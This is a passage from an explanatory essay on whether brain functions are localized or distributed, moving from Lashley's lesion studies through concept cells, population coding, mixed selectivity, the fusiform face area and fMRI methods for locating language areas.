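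Thomas and Weir (1975), in *The effects of lesions in the frontal or posterior association cortex*, then tested the idea on 22 new rats, following Lashley's procedure as closely as possible. Parietal lesions of 5 to 10 percent of the cortex made the rats worse at maze III. Lesions of similar size at the front tip of the brain did not, and neither did sham operations, in which the surgeon opened the scalp but left the brain alone. Damage to the inner surface of the frontal cortex also made rats worse at the maze. These deficits were small compared with those of Lashley's rats with large lesions, so the amount of damage still matters. But lesions of similar size had different effects depending on their location, which refutes equipotentiality across the whole cortex for maze III, the task on which Lashley had mainly based it.

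### Assemblies and connections

In 1949 Donald Hebb, a Canadian psychologist who had finished his doctorate under Lashley, published a theory of how a memory could be scattered and still consist of particular cells. In *The Organization of Behavior* he proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. Neurons that are often active together would thus become linked into what he called a cell assembly. Stimulating part of the assembly would set off the rest, and activity could circulate in it after the stimulus ended. *Searching basic units in memory traces* lists Lashley's lesions among the findings that led Hebb to suppose that these assemblies were widely distributed.

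Lashley had concluded from scattered damage that memory could not depend on specific cells and connections. Hebb's theory offered another explanation. If an assembly has many members with many links, a small lesion removes some of them but leaves enough for the memory to survive, and a larger lesion weakens it further. Hebb had a theory, not an experiment, so he could show only that Lashley's conclusion did not follow. The two men were also closer than their reputations suggest. Orbach (1999), in *Precis of The Neuropsychological Theories of Lashley and Hebb*, points out that Lashley had used the idea of circulating activity twelve years before Hebb's book, and that he turned down Hebb's offer to write the book together.

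Lashley also assumed that memory is a single function, but the case of a patient known as H.M. showed that it is not. The surgeon William Scoville had treated H.M.'s epilepsy by removing the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. In 1957 Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported that H.M. was still intelligent and could hold a conversation, but forgot new events almost as soon as his attention moved on. His memory loss was far too severe and selective to be explained by the amount of tissue removed.

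H.M. could still remember much of his early life, so the missing tissue could not have been the only store of those memories. His case is therefore compatible with Lashley's view that established memories are spread through the cortex. It also did not persuade everyone at once. APS's *Making and Remaking Memory* describes hippocampal research as being in crisis in the 1960s, because similar lesions in rats and monkeys did not produce the same deficits. Researchers first reproduced the impairment in monkeys in 1978.

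In 1965 the American neurologist Norman Geschwind revived the study of disconnection syndromes, disorders that arise when damage separates two working areas. In one example, a patient can write but cannot read, even what he has just written. Damage has disabled his left visual cortex. His right visual cortex still works, but the damage has also cut the fibres that would carry its signals to the language areas on the left. Lashley had claimed in 1930 that there was no direct evidence, even in humans, for sharply defined paths whose interruption removes one isolated function. Reading is not the elementary kind of function he had in mind, but its selective loss is hard to reconcile with his view that such connections matter little. This evidence was available when Lashley wrote, because the French neurologist Jules Dejerine had described a patient of this kind in 1892. These cases do not show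 how a single memory is stored within the areas that the fibres connect.

### Finding the cells of one memory

Lashley could destroy tissue only in bulk. Since the 2000s, experimenters have been able to pick out the neurons that take part in one memory and kill or activate just those. In 2009 Sheena Josselyn's group in Toronto raised the level of a protein in some neurons of the mouse amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is important for fear. The extra protein made those neurons more likely to be recruited into a new memory. The group then taught the mice to fear a tone and killed those neurons, and the mice lost much of their fear of the tone. Killing a similar number of neurons at random had no such effect, so the amount of tissue lost, which is what matters under mass action, cannot explain the difference.

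In 2012 Susumu Tonegawa's group at MIT ran the opposite test. They used mice whose neurons would make a light-sensitive protein if they were active during a chosen period, and gave the mice electric shocks in one box during that period. Later they put the mice in a different box, where they had never been shocked, and shone light on the marked cells in the hippocampus. The mice froze in fear. When the marked cells came from an experience without shocks, the light did not make the mice freeze. Contrary to what Lashley wrote in 1930, memory does depend on individual cells, or at least on particular groups of them.

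However, an engram includes more than a single group of cells in one place. In 2022 Dheeraj Roy, Tonegawa and colleagues examined 247 regions of the mouse brain for cells that were active when the animal learned to fear a box and active again when it remembered. They identified 117 regions that probably held part of the engram. Reactivating cells in several regions together produced stronger recall than reactivating cells in one. Lashley was therefore right that one memory can occupy much of the brain, although many of these regions lie outside the cortex. According to Orbach, Lashley believed that the brain holds many copies of the same trace. The 117 regions may instead hold different parts of the memory, such as what the box looked like and how the shock felt, in which case one region could not simply replace another.

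## Why did neuroscientists turn from single neurons to populations?

By the 1950s physiologists could record from one neuron at a time, so they no longer had to rely on lesions as Lashley had. Their early results strongly favoured localization, at a far smaller scale than Broca's convolutions.

### One cell at a time

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, recorded from the visual cortex of 24 anaesthetised cats while shining spots and slits of light into their eyes. One neuron fired strongly to a vertical slit, but not to a horizontal slit through the same place or a large spot that covered the whole region where light affected the neuron. When they mapped this region with smaller stimuli, they found an upright strip where light excited the neuron, with areas on both sides where light inhibited it. A vertical slit filled the strip and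 missed the sides, while a horizontal slit covered a little of the strip and more of the sides, so its effects cancelled out. Other neurons had similar maps at other angles.

Recording single neurons was slow. Hubel and Wiesel recorded several hundred neurons but based their findings on 45, each of which they studied for two to nine hours.

In 1972 the British physiologist Horace Barlow turned findings like these into a general theory of perception. His paper *Single Units and Sensation* proposed five "speculative dogmas". First, the nervous system is best understood at the level of interactions between cells. Second, the senses represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. Third, both development and experience match each neuron's trigger feature, the pattern that makes it fire, to patterns that recur in the animal's surroundings. Fourth, perception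 corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each of which represents something about as complex as what a word stands for. Fifth, faster firing in such a neuron corresponds to greater certainty that its trigger feature is present.

Barlow argued for a small number of active neurons rather than just one. The more extreme idea, that a single neuron represents a single person or thing, is called the grandmother cell. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) traces the name to a joke that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT in 1969. In Lettvin's story, a surgeon treats a man's troubled relationship with his mother by removing the brain cells that encode her, then starts studying grandmother cells. At about the same time, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed a related idea, "gnostic units". Hubel and Wiesel later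 doubted that anyone would find a grandmother cell, but admitted that they had "no good alternative to offer".

Barwich argues that nobody disproved the idea of a grandmother cell and that it faded because it was too vague. For example, it was unclear whether the cell should respond to one's own grandmother or to any grandmother, and whether it should respond to her voice as well as her face.

### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

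The best evidence for anything like a grandmother cell came from people with severe epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, in eight of these patients. In a morning session, they showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. Later they showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had made a neuron respond.

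The team recorded 993 units, each of which was either one neuron or a few neurons whose spikes the electrode could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and those 132 responded on average to only 2.8 percent of the pictures. To test whether a unit responded to a person rather than just one photograph, the team measured how well its firing separated all the pictures of that person from the rest. They repeated the measurement with 99 random sets of pictures, and counted the unit as invariant only if its firing separated the person's pictures better than it separated any of the random sets. Fifty-one units passed, most of them for particular people.

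One neuron in a patient's hippocampus fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, but not for pictures of her with Brad Pitt. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, images of her in her Catwoman costume, and her written name. The photographs and the name share no visual features, so the neuron's response must depend on something more abstract. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells.

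Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found grandmother cells. Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two different people or things. The team also pointed out that if a neuron responded to only one thing out of everything a patient knew, they would have been unlikely to come across that thing in a half-hour session with about ninety pictures.

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), turned this remark into a calculation. They defined sparseness, $a$, as the fraction of all the things a person can recognise that make a given neuron fire. Suppose that a person recognises 20,000 things and that a neuron responds to 100 of them, so that $a$ is 0.005. If an experimenter shows 88 unrelated pictures, the chances of no response and of exactly one are

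$$P(0) = 0.995^{88} \approx 0.64, \qquad P(1) = 88 \times 0.005 \times 0.995^{87} \approx 0.28$$

The neuron has a 0.36 probability of responding to at least one picture, and in about 80 percent of those cases it responds to exactly one. An experimenter who records a response would therefore usually see what looks like a grandmother cell, although the neuron has 99 other triggers.

Waydo and colleagues worked in the other direction, from the observed responses to the likely value of $a$. They used 1,425 units from 34 sessions and estimated that $a$ lies between 0.2 and 1 percent. At 0.54 percent, a typical picture would activate about five million of the roughly one billion neurons in the region, and each neuron would respond to between 50 and 150 different things. (Interpretability researchers found that many MLP neurons also respond to several unrelated things, which they explain by superposition.)

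The estimate assumes that all neurons are equally selective, which is probably wrong. With $a$ at 0.54 percent, the model predicts about 16 responsive units in a typical session, responding to about 18 pictures between them. The recordings contained only about 8 responsive units, but these responded to about 16 pictures. So fewer neurons respond than the model predicts, and those that respond are less selective than predicted. Waydo and colleagues also warned that their estimate may be too high, because electrodes miss silent neurons and because the patients knew the people in the pictures well. Even if the true figure is several times lower, each neuron would still respond to many different stimuli.

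These neurons are unusually selective. Rolls and Tovee (1995) had found, in recordings from the temporal visual cortex of monkeys, that the identity of a face was distributed over the population of neurons. Waydo and colleagues put the sparseness of that code at about 33 percent. Rolls and Tovee argued that a distributed code is very efficient for telling similar faces apart.

The medial temporal lobe also carries information that is easier to find in many neurons together than in any one. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded 4,917 units there in 25 patients as they viewed ten pictures from each of ten categories. A program trained on the population's activity could identify the category of pictures it had not been trained on. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human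 Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) also reports that hippocampal neurons encode visual categories in a distributed way. These results are compatible with concept cells, because a program that reads many neurons at once can add up small differences in firing that would not count as a response in any one of them.

### Reading a direction from many neurons

Barlow's theory fits cells with narrow, word-like triggers best. In the part of the monkey's motor cortex that deals with the arm, Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, found almost the opposite. They trained monkeys to reach from a central button to one of eight buttons around it, and recorded from 282 neurons. No neuron was active for only one or two neighbouring directions. For 224 of them, the firing rate $d$ during a movement $M$ followed a simple curve:

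$$d(M) = b + k\cos\theta$$

Here $b$ is the neuron's baseline rate, $k$ is the strength of its tuning, and $\theta$ is the angle between the movement and the neuron's preferred direction, for which it fires most. The curve is broad, so the rate changes with almost any change of direction. But the rate alone doesn't identify the direction, because movements 30 degrees to either side of the preferred direction produce the same rate.

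Georgopoulos and colleagues resolved the ambiguity by combining the neurons. They drew an arrow for each neuron along its preferred direction $\mathbf{C}_i$, made its length equal to the change in firing from baseline, and added the arrows together. If a neuron fired below its baseline, its arrow pointed the opposite way. The sum is the population vector:

$$\mathbf{P}(M) = \sum_i \left(d_i(M) - b_i\right)\mathbf{C}_i$$

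Three neurons are enough to show how it works if movements are confined to a flat surface. Let their preferred directions be 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and let each have a baseline of 20 spikes per second and a $k$ of 10. The monkey moves its arm at 30 degrees, which isn't the preferred direction of any of the three.

| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Change from baseline | Contribution (x, y) |
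|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 28.7 | +8.7 | (8.7, 0) |
| 120° | 20.0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 240° | 11.3 | −8.7 | (4.3, 7.5) |
| Sum | | | (13.0, 7.5) |

The arrow from (0, 0) to (13.0, 7.5) points at 30 degrees, the direction of the movement. The neuron that prefers 240 degrees contributes to this result by firing *less* than usual. Without that neuron, the sum would point at 0 degrees.

The population vector missed the true direction by an average of 15.8 degrees when computed from all 224 neurons, and by about 30 degrees when computed from 12 picked at random. A population like this loses accuracy gradually as it loses neurons, and it matters little which ones it loses. Lashley had claimed roughly the same for the whole cortex. Here, though, each neuron has a definite role that an experimenter can measure.

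A successful population vector shows that an observer can work out the direction of movement from these neurons, but not that the brain or spinal cord does so by adding up vectors. A rival account holds that neurons in motor cortex generate rhythmic patterns that serve as building blocks for muscle activity. This account fits the firing of both single neurons and populations well, and it explains many responses that look odd if the neurons are assumed to encode direction.

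### Why specialised neurons are not enough

The population vector combines neurons that all encode the same variable. But many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, respond to combinations of variables, such as a picture and the task the animal is doing, a property called mixed selectivity. For a long time this seemed like a nuisance, because nobody could say what such a neuron was for. A simple logical problem, exclusive-or (XOR), shows why a brain might need mixed selectivity.

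Miller and Fusi (2013) use pairs of pictures to illustrate the problem. An animal sees A or B, followed by A′ or B′, and should respond only if the two pictures belong together (A with A′, or B with B′). Suppose one neuron, the readout, has to make this decision. A linear readout multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold $T$.

Now suppose that every input neuron is specialised, so that it encodes either the first picture or the second. Let $f$ be the total input from the neurons that encode the first picture, and $g$ the total from those that encode the second. The readout has to satisfy four conditions:

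$$f(A) + g(A') > T, \qquad f(B) + g(B') > T$$
$$f(A) + g(B') \le T, \qquad f(B) + g(A') \le T$$

The two conditions in the top row add up to a total greater than $2T$, and the two in the bottom row add up to at most $2T$. But both totals are the sum of the same four numbers, so the conditions contradict each other. More specialised neurons would not help, and neither would neurons that respond to a plain sum of the two variables, because both would only change the values of $f$ and $g$.

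Adding a single neuron with non-linear mixed selectivity solves the problem. This neuron fires only when A is followed by A′. The two specialised neurons each have a weight of −1, and the mixed neuron has a weight of 2. The readout has a threshold of −0.5, so it fires unless its net input is inhibitory.

| Pictures | A neuron | A′ neuron | Mixed neuron | Weighted sum | Readout fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
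| A, A′ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| A, B′ | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | no |
| B, A′ | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | no |
| B, B′ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |

The activity of the two specialised neurons places the four cases at the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. The mixed neuron adds a third dimension and lifts one corner out of the plane, so a flat sheet can separate the two pairs. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue more generally that specialised neurons produce low-dimensional activity, and that a linear readout of such activity cannot produce many of the responses that depend on several variables at once.

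### What the prefrontal neurons did

In 2013 Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi, Earl Miller and others looked for this advantage in recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys. The monkeys had to remember two objects in order. In some blocks of trials they then had to recognise the sequence, and in others they had to recall it by looking at the objects in order. Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two tasks made 24 conditions. One neuron responded mostly to objects A and D when they came second, but only in the recall task and only after object C.

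The team first tested whether the population carried information that single neurons did not seem to have. They added noise to each neuron's data until its average firing was the same in both tasks. A program could still identify the monkey's task from all the neurons together. This is possible because a neuron may fire more in the recall task after one object and less after another. These differences cancel in the neuron's average but remain in the individual conditions.

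They then measured dimensionality, the smallest number of axes needed to locate all 24 activity patterns. Noise makes it hard to measure directly, so they counted how many ways of sorting the conditions into "respond" and "don't respond" a linear readout could learn. If that number is $N_c$, the dimensionality is

$$d = \log_2 N_c$$

Activity across 24 conditions can have at most 24 dimensions, which allow $2^{24}$ (nearly 17 million) ways of sorting the conditions. The recorded activity reached this maximum while the monkeys held both objects in memory, but only after the team added artificial neurons made by relabelling the objects in the real data. Simulated specialised neurons with the same amount of noise stayed below 8 dimensions, which allows fewer than 256 ways of sorting.

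High dimensionality alone is not evidence for a distributed code, because 24 grandmother cells, one for each condition, would also produce 24 dimensions. Rigotti and colleagues ruled this out by showing that many neurons were active in each condition and that the most selective ones contributed little to the result.

When the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task, dimensionality fell. The team ruled out the number of trials, the average firing rate and the variability of single neurons as explanations for the drop. This suggests that the monkeys relied on the mixed responses, but the evidence is only correlational, because nobody lowered the dimensionality to see whether that caused errors.

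Later experiments gave conflicting results about error trials. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023), mice had to combine two visual cues to work out which way to turn, which is an XOR problem. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, each neuron carried on average 86 percent less information about the correct combination when the mouse chose wrongly. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* (2022) found no such drop in monkeys, where its measure of non-linear mixing in prefrontal neurons averaged 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on errors. This result may be compatible with the one from Rigotti's team, since the 2022 study averaged over single neurons and Rigotti's team measured the whole population. If neurons become more alike on error trials, dimensionality can fall even though each neuron mixes variables as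 much as before.

### Is the mixing random?

The easiest way to get mixed selectivity is to connect neurons at random. Random connections produce many different combinations of inputs, and a readout can learn to select the useful ones. If the brain worked this way, there would be little point in studying any one neuron, since its responses would depend on which connections it happened to receive.

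*Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2014) found that models with fixed random connections only partly explain the mixed selectivity recorded in monkey prefrontal cortex. The models came closer to the data when their connections changed according to a rule based on Hebb's. Neurons with mixed selectivity can also fall into groups with similar responses. *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) calls this categorical mixed selectivity, and uses "category-free" for mixed selectivity without such groups.

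A stronger reply is that biology often favours neurons that encode one variable each. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, base this on the facts that neurons cannot fire at a negative rate and that spikes use energy. Suppose two neurons must encode two independent variables, $x$ and $y$, which each range from −1 to 1. If each neuron encodes one variable, it needs a baseline firing rate of 1 to keep its rate from falling below zero. If the neurons instead encode the mixtures $(x+y)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt{2}$, which range from −1.41 to 1.41, each needs a baseline of 1.41. The mixed code carries the same information but uses 41 percent more spikes on average.

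Energy use, like injury, therefore makes the neurons' own axes special. But the energy saved by aligning variables with those axes depends on the task. The mixtures reach 1.41 only when both variables are at their extremes together. If the possible values of $x$ and $y$ fill a circle instead of a square, this never happens, and mixing uses no extra energy. So the theory predicts specialised neurons for some combinations of variables and mixed neurons for others.

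Whittington and Dorrell also discuss an artificial network that learns a version of XOR with an additional input, which separates the right answers from the wrong ones by some distance. If the distance is large, the network uses this input and needs only two hidden units. If it is small, the network solves the XOR problem itself and uses four hidden units, one for each combination of inputs. These four units show that a neuron can have mixed selectivity and still be easy to interpret.

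Whittington and Dorrell point to evidence from the brain that some prefrontal neurons seem tuned to abstract variables, such as progress through a task. They concede that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated", especially for vision, where researchers often don't know what the brain is computing. The calculation above is sound for plain sums of two variables, but a decision that depends on a combination of variables still requires non-linear mixing.

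### Two ways to explain a thought

In 2021 David Barack and John Krakauer argued that neuroscientists hold two ideas of what counts as explaining cognition. They call one Sherringtonian, after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by tracing the connections between nerve cells. On this view, explaining cognition means describing which neurons are connected, what each does to its inputs and where it sends the result. In the standard account of the moving-dots task, for example, MT sends signals to LIP, where firing builds up until it reaches the level that triggers an eye movement.

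Barack and Krakauer call the other view Hopfieldian, after the physicist John Hopfield, who modelled memories as stable states of a whole network. On this view, an explanation describes a space of possible population states and how activity moves through it. For the same task, researchers can plot prefrontal activity on two axes, one for the strength of the motion and one for the choice. As the monkey decides, the activity traces a path through this space, and stronger motion pushes it further along the motion axis. Neurons produce the path, but they enter the explanation only when someone asks how the brain implements it. They compare this to explaining a broken window by the speed and hardness of the ball, and leaving the ball's molecules for a later question.

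Barack and Krakauer favour the Hopfieldian view but concede that its supporters often overstate the argument from XOR. The proof above rules out only a linear readout of specialised neurons. A single neuron could still compute XOR by combining its inputs non-linearly, and experimenters have observed XOR-like computations in individual human neurons kept alive outside the brain. The better objection to the Sherringtonian view is that the brain would need an enormous number of small circuits if every combination an animal might need to recognise required its own.

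The Hopfieldian view has a different weakness, which is that a plot of population activity can hide important differences. Place cells fire when a rat is at one location, while grid cells fire at many locations arranged in a hexagonal pattern. Whittington and Dorrell point out that the two populations look very similar when researchers reduce their activity to a few dimensions, although the cells seem to serve different purposes. They admit that this is slightly unfair, since other analyses would reveal the difference. A description of a population's possible states also isn't enough to predict the effects of an injury. Wernicke could predict conduction aphasia because he knew which fibres connected which areas, and he could not have done so from the possible states of the language system alone.

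I do not think the objections are symmetrical in practice.

Treating an injury requires knowing which cells and connections to act on, but an explanation of why two differently wired brains make the same decision can often omit those details.

### New electrodes and new arguments

CCN's *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), a conference workshop announcement, attributes the rise of the population view to dense recordings of many neurons and to the failure of single cells to explain much of cognition. The arguments for the population view came before the dense recordings. Georgopoulos and colleagues computed the population vector from neurons they had recorded one at a time with standard methods, and Rigotti's team made the case for mixed selectivity by combining neurons that had not been recorded together, so neither result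 depended on the new electrodes.

The older technology helped make single neurons look simpler than they were. An experimenter who can study only a few dozen cells, for hours each, will tend to choose cells that respond clearly to something. Hubel and Wiesel acknowledged that they might have missed many quiet neurons, and Georgopoulos and colleagues selected neurons whose activity changed when the monkey moved its arm. According to Waydo and colleagues, a fine four-wire electrode in the rat hippocampus has 120 to 140 neurons within range, but researchers typically identify one to five of them.

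Serre and Pavlick (2025) note in *From Prediction to Understanding* that probes can now record from thousands of neurons over long periods. Recording neurons together lets researchers follow a population through a single decision. If they record the neurons on different days, they have to combine separate trials and assume the animal was in a similar state each time. Rigotti's team found that ignoring the correlations between neurons made little difference to what they could decode, but this may not hold for other tasks.

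Recording from more neurons has not settled how large a population has to be. MacLean and Hatsopoulos write that a code involves more than one neuron, but that it remains unclear how many it involves and how far they spread across the cortex.

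## Do brain areas have functions of their own?

Recording from single neurons requires electrodes inside the skull, so researchers can do it in only a few patients. Most studies of healthy people use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects the rise in blood oxygen that follows neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, blocks a few millimetres across that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. Studies using this coarser method revived the argument about localization in the 1990s, and much of the argument concerned one small piece of cortex on the underside of the brain.

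### An area for faces

Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, scanned 15 people while they looked at faces and at common objects. In 12 of them, part of the fusiform gyrus, a fold at the bottom of the temporal lobe, was significantly more active for faces. That comparison proves little by itself, because faces differ from other objects in many ways, such as being alive and attracting more attention.

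Kanwisher and her colleagues therefore located the region in each person separately, then tested it with new comparisons. It responded more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, more to faces than to houses, and more to faces with the hair hidden than to hands. Hands are also human body parts, so the region was not simply responding to anything human. It still preferred faces when people had to match successive pictures of faces or hands, which required attention to both. The team concluded that the region is specialised for perceiving faces.

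Some researchers accepted the data but thought the face area had the more general function of recognizing individual members of any category in which a person is an expert. On their view, it responds more strongly to faces because nearly everyone is an expert on faces. Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001) posed a more radical challenge in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*. They argued that the whole region around the face area represents every kind of object through a pattern of strong and weak responses.

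### Decoding the weak responses

Haxby's team showed six people pictures from eight categories: faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled images. They split each person's data into even and odd scanning runs and compared the patterns across voxels. They counted a comparison as correct if, for example, the even-run pattern for chairs correlated better with the odd-run pattern for chairs than with the one for shoes. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

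A made-up example with four voxels shows why this can find information that a map of average activity misses.

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs, even runs | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chairs, odd runs | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Shoes, odd runs | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The average response is the same in every row, but the two chair patterns correlate at 0.71, while chairs and shoes correlate at −0.71. If houses produced a response of 5 in all four voxels, an ordinary map would label this patch a house area, although its weaker responses also distinguish chairs from shoes.

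Haxby's team identified the category in 96 percent of comparisons when they used all the voxels that responded differently to different categories. They then removed every voxel that responded most to either of the two categories being compared, and accuracy fell only to 94 percent. Blurring in the scanner might have spread the signal into neighbouring voxels, so they removed the neighbours too. This discarded 58 percent of the voxels on average, but accuracy was still 92 percent. The patterns also carried over from photographs to line drawings, which makes brightness or contrast an unlikely explanation.

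Using only the voxels that responded most to faces, Haxby and colleagues could distinguish the categories with 83 percent accuracy overall, and every category except shoes better than chance. They concluded that the face area is part of a wider representation of all objects.

This argument has a gap. When the team compared faces with houses, they removed the voxels that preferred either one but kept those that preferred cats. Cats have faces, and the cat-preferring voxels distinguished human faces from other categories with 96 percent accuracy. Some of the supposedly non-face voxels may therefore have responded to faces nearly as strongly as the voxels they removed.

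Cowell and Cottrell trained a model of visual processing on six categories of picture and applied pattern analysis to its object-encoding layer. The results agreed with Haxby's and also with those of Spiridon and Kanwisher (2002), which had appeared to contradict Haxby's. Since one architecture can produce both results, neither is good evidence about which architecture the brain has.

### What happens under an electrode

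Even if the face area contains information about shoes, the brain may not use it to see shoes. Decoding cannot show whether it does, so researchers have to intervene in the area to find out.

In *Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus* (2014), Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues studied ten epilepsy patients, five with electrodes on the left fusiform gyrus and five on the right. Both sides contained sites that responded selectively to faces. During stimulation, all five patients with electrodes on the right reported that a face changed. One told the experimenter, "You just turned into somebody else." Stimulation on the left produced sparkles, moving lights or no effect, even at strongly face-selective sites. A site can therefore respond selectively to faces even if stimulating it does not change how they look.

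Those patients mostly described changes in real faces. In *Facephenes and rainbows*, Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017) asked how stimulation affects the appearance of other objects. When they stimulated the face area, their patient saw an illusory face whichever object he looked at. Stimulating nearby colour-preferring sites produced illusory rainbows. While looking at a ball, he reported "an eye, an eye and a mouth, sideways", according to the transcript in Discover's *Facephenes*. He noticed no change in the objects themselves. The team, which included Kanwisher, inferred that the face area contributes only to the perception of faces, even if a decoder can find other information there.

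This is strong evidence that the area can produce the experience of a face, but weaker evidence that it does nothing else. An electrode excites the cells around it together, so it may reveal their shared preference for faces without reproducing the fine pattern that would carry information about shoes. The patient's descriptions were also brief and halting, and he might have missed a subtle change in the ball. The location is also puzzling, because Discover places the effective points on the left, where Rangarajan's team had found no effect on faces.

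Monkeys have several such areas, called face patches, which are not entirely exclusive to faces. Neuroscience News' *Altered Perceptions* describes experiments in which stimulating a face patch also changed how some other objects looked, including objects to which the patch's neurons did not respond at all. Patches further forward were more specialised for faces than the one furthest back, which is probably the earliest stage of face processing.

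In *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* (2020), Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues tested the localized and distributed accounts against each other. They recorded from 357 sites in the temporal cortex of eight patients, of which 48 were selective for human faces. A program trained on all the sites could distinguish faces from other pictures in every patient. Without the face-selective sites, it succeeded in only two. When the team instead removed all the other active sites, performance fell by an average of 4.9 percent. Stimulation distorted patients' perception of faces only when applied to the rear part of the fusiform face area.

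These results favour localization more than Haxby's do. Most of the information about whether a picture showed a face was in a small set of sites, and the distorting effect of stimulation was even more local. The results don't quite refute his study, because electrodes sample scattered points while fMRI covers the whole surface, and many weak signals can add up.

### Why a widespread effect can look local

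Most fMRI studies before pattern decoding tested each voxel separately and coloured in the ones that passed a strict statistical threshold, producing the familiar image of a brain with a few bright blobs. Noble, Curtiss and colleagues (2024) argue in *The tip of the iceberg* that this method shows only the strongest part of a much wider signal, and that later studies then concentrate on the same spots.

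A calculation shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that a task raises activity by exactly the same amount in 1,000 places, and that this rise is half as large as the typical variation between people (one standard deviation). With $n$ participants, the expected test score at each place is

$$z = 0.5\sqrt{n}$$

with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. To keep the chance of even one false alarm among 1,000 tests to about 5 percent, the researcher requires a score above 3.89.

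| Participants | Expected score | Places that pass, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.24 | about 49 |
| 100 | 5.00 | about 870 |

With 20 participants, the published map would show 49 active places, which differ from the other 951 only by luck. In real studies effects vary in size, so the places shown as active are usually ones where the effect is strong, but a blank area is still only weak evidence that there is no effect there.

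Noble's earlier work measured the loss in real data from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of brain scans. According to Medical Xpress (2022), tests at the smallest scales, such as a connection between two areas, detected only about 10 percent of effects, while tests on whole networks detected over 80 percent. But a positive result for a whole network means only that something in it changed, and the change could be confined to one part.

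In 2012 two groups collected enough data to detect effects too small for ordinary brain activation maps. One group, led by Javier Gonzalez-Castillo, scanned three people a hundred times each as they judged whether characters were letters or numbers. Activity followed the timing of the task in more than 95 percent of the brain, though it rose and fell differently in different regions. A task also changes alertness, eye movements and readiness to press a button, so the result doesn't show that 95 percent of the brain helps to recognise letters.

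### Language, one brain at a time

Averaging activity across people also makes specialised areas look general. Researchers usually align everyone's brain to a standard template and average the activity at each point, but functional areas sit in slightly different places in different people. A point on the template may fall in a language area in one person and, in another, in a neighbouring area that responds to demanding tasks of any kind, so in the average that point appears to do both jobs. *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* identifies this as a particular problem for language, because its frontal and temporal areas have such neighbours. *The Domain-General Multiple Demand Network Is More Active in Early Balanced Bilinguals* points out that scanning more people does not help, because the brains remain misaligned.

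Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, and her colleagues use the same remedy Kanwisher had used for faces. They find the language areas in each person by comparing brain activity during sentences with activity during strings of made-up words, then measure how those areas respond to something else. In 2011 Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher tested arithmetic, holding information in mind, suppressing a misleading response, and music. Earlier studies had attributed all of these to language areas, but the individually defined areas showed little or no response to any of them. The selection method did not guarantee this result, because an area that responds more to sentences than to made-up words could also respond to music.

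In 2012 the same approach revealed two kinds of cortex within Broca's area. Some parts responded selectively to language, while others right beside them responded to many demanding tasks. People who disagreed about whether Broca's area was "for" language may therefore have been averaging over both kinds.

Language is the strongest current case for localization of a high-level ability, but it is localized only to a network of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left. Within that network, language is distributed, and the division of labour is much less clear. Fedorenko's group reported in 2020 that no part of the network responded to grammar without also responding to the meanings of words.

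### Old tissue, new uses

The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson reached nearly the opposite conclusion from brain imaging. In 2010 he reviewed 1,469 fMRI experiments from eleven domains, such as vision, memory, language and reasoning, and found that a typical region of cortex was active in nine of them. He called the underlying principle neural reuse, meaning that evolution and development keep putting existing circuits to new uses instead of building a new one for each ability. An area would then serve many tasks, though it might perform the same kind of operation in each.

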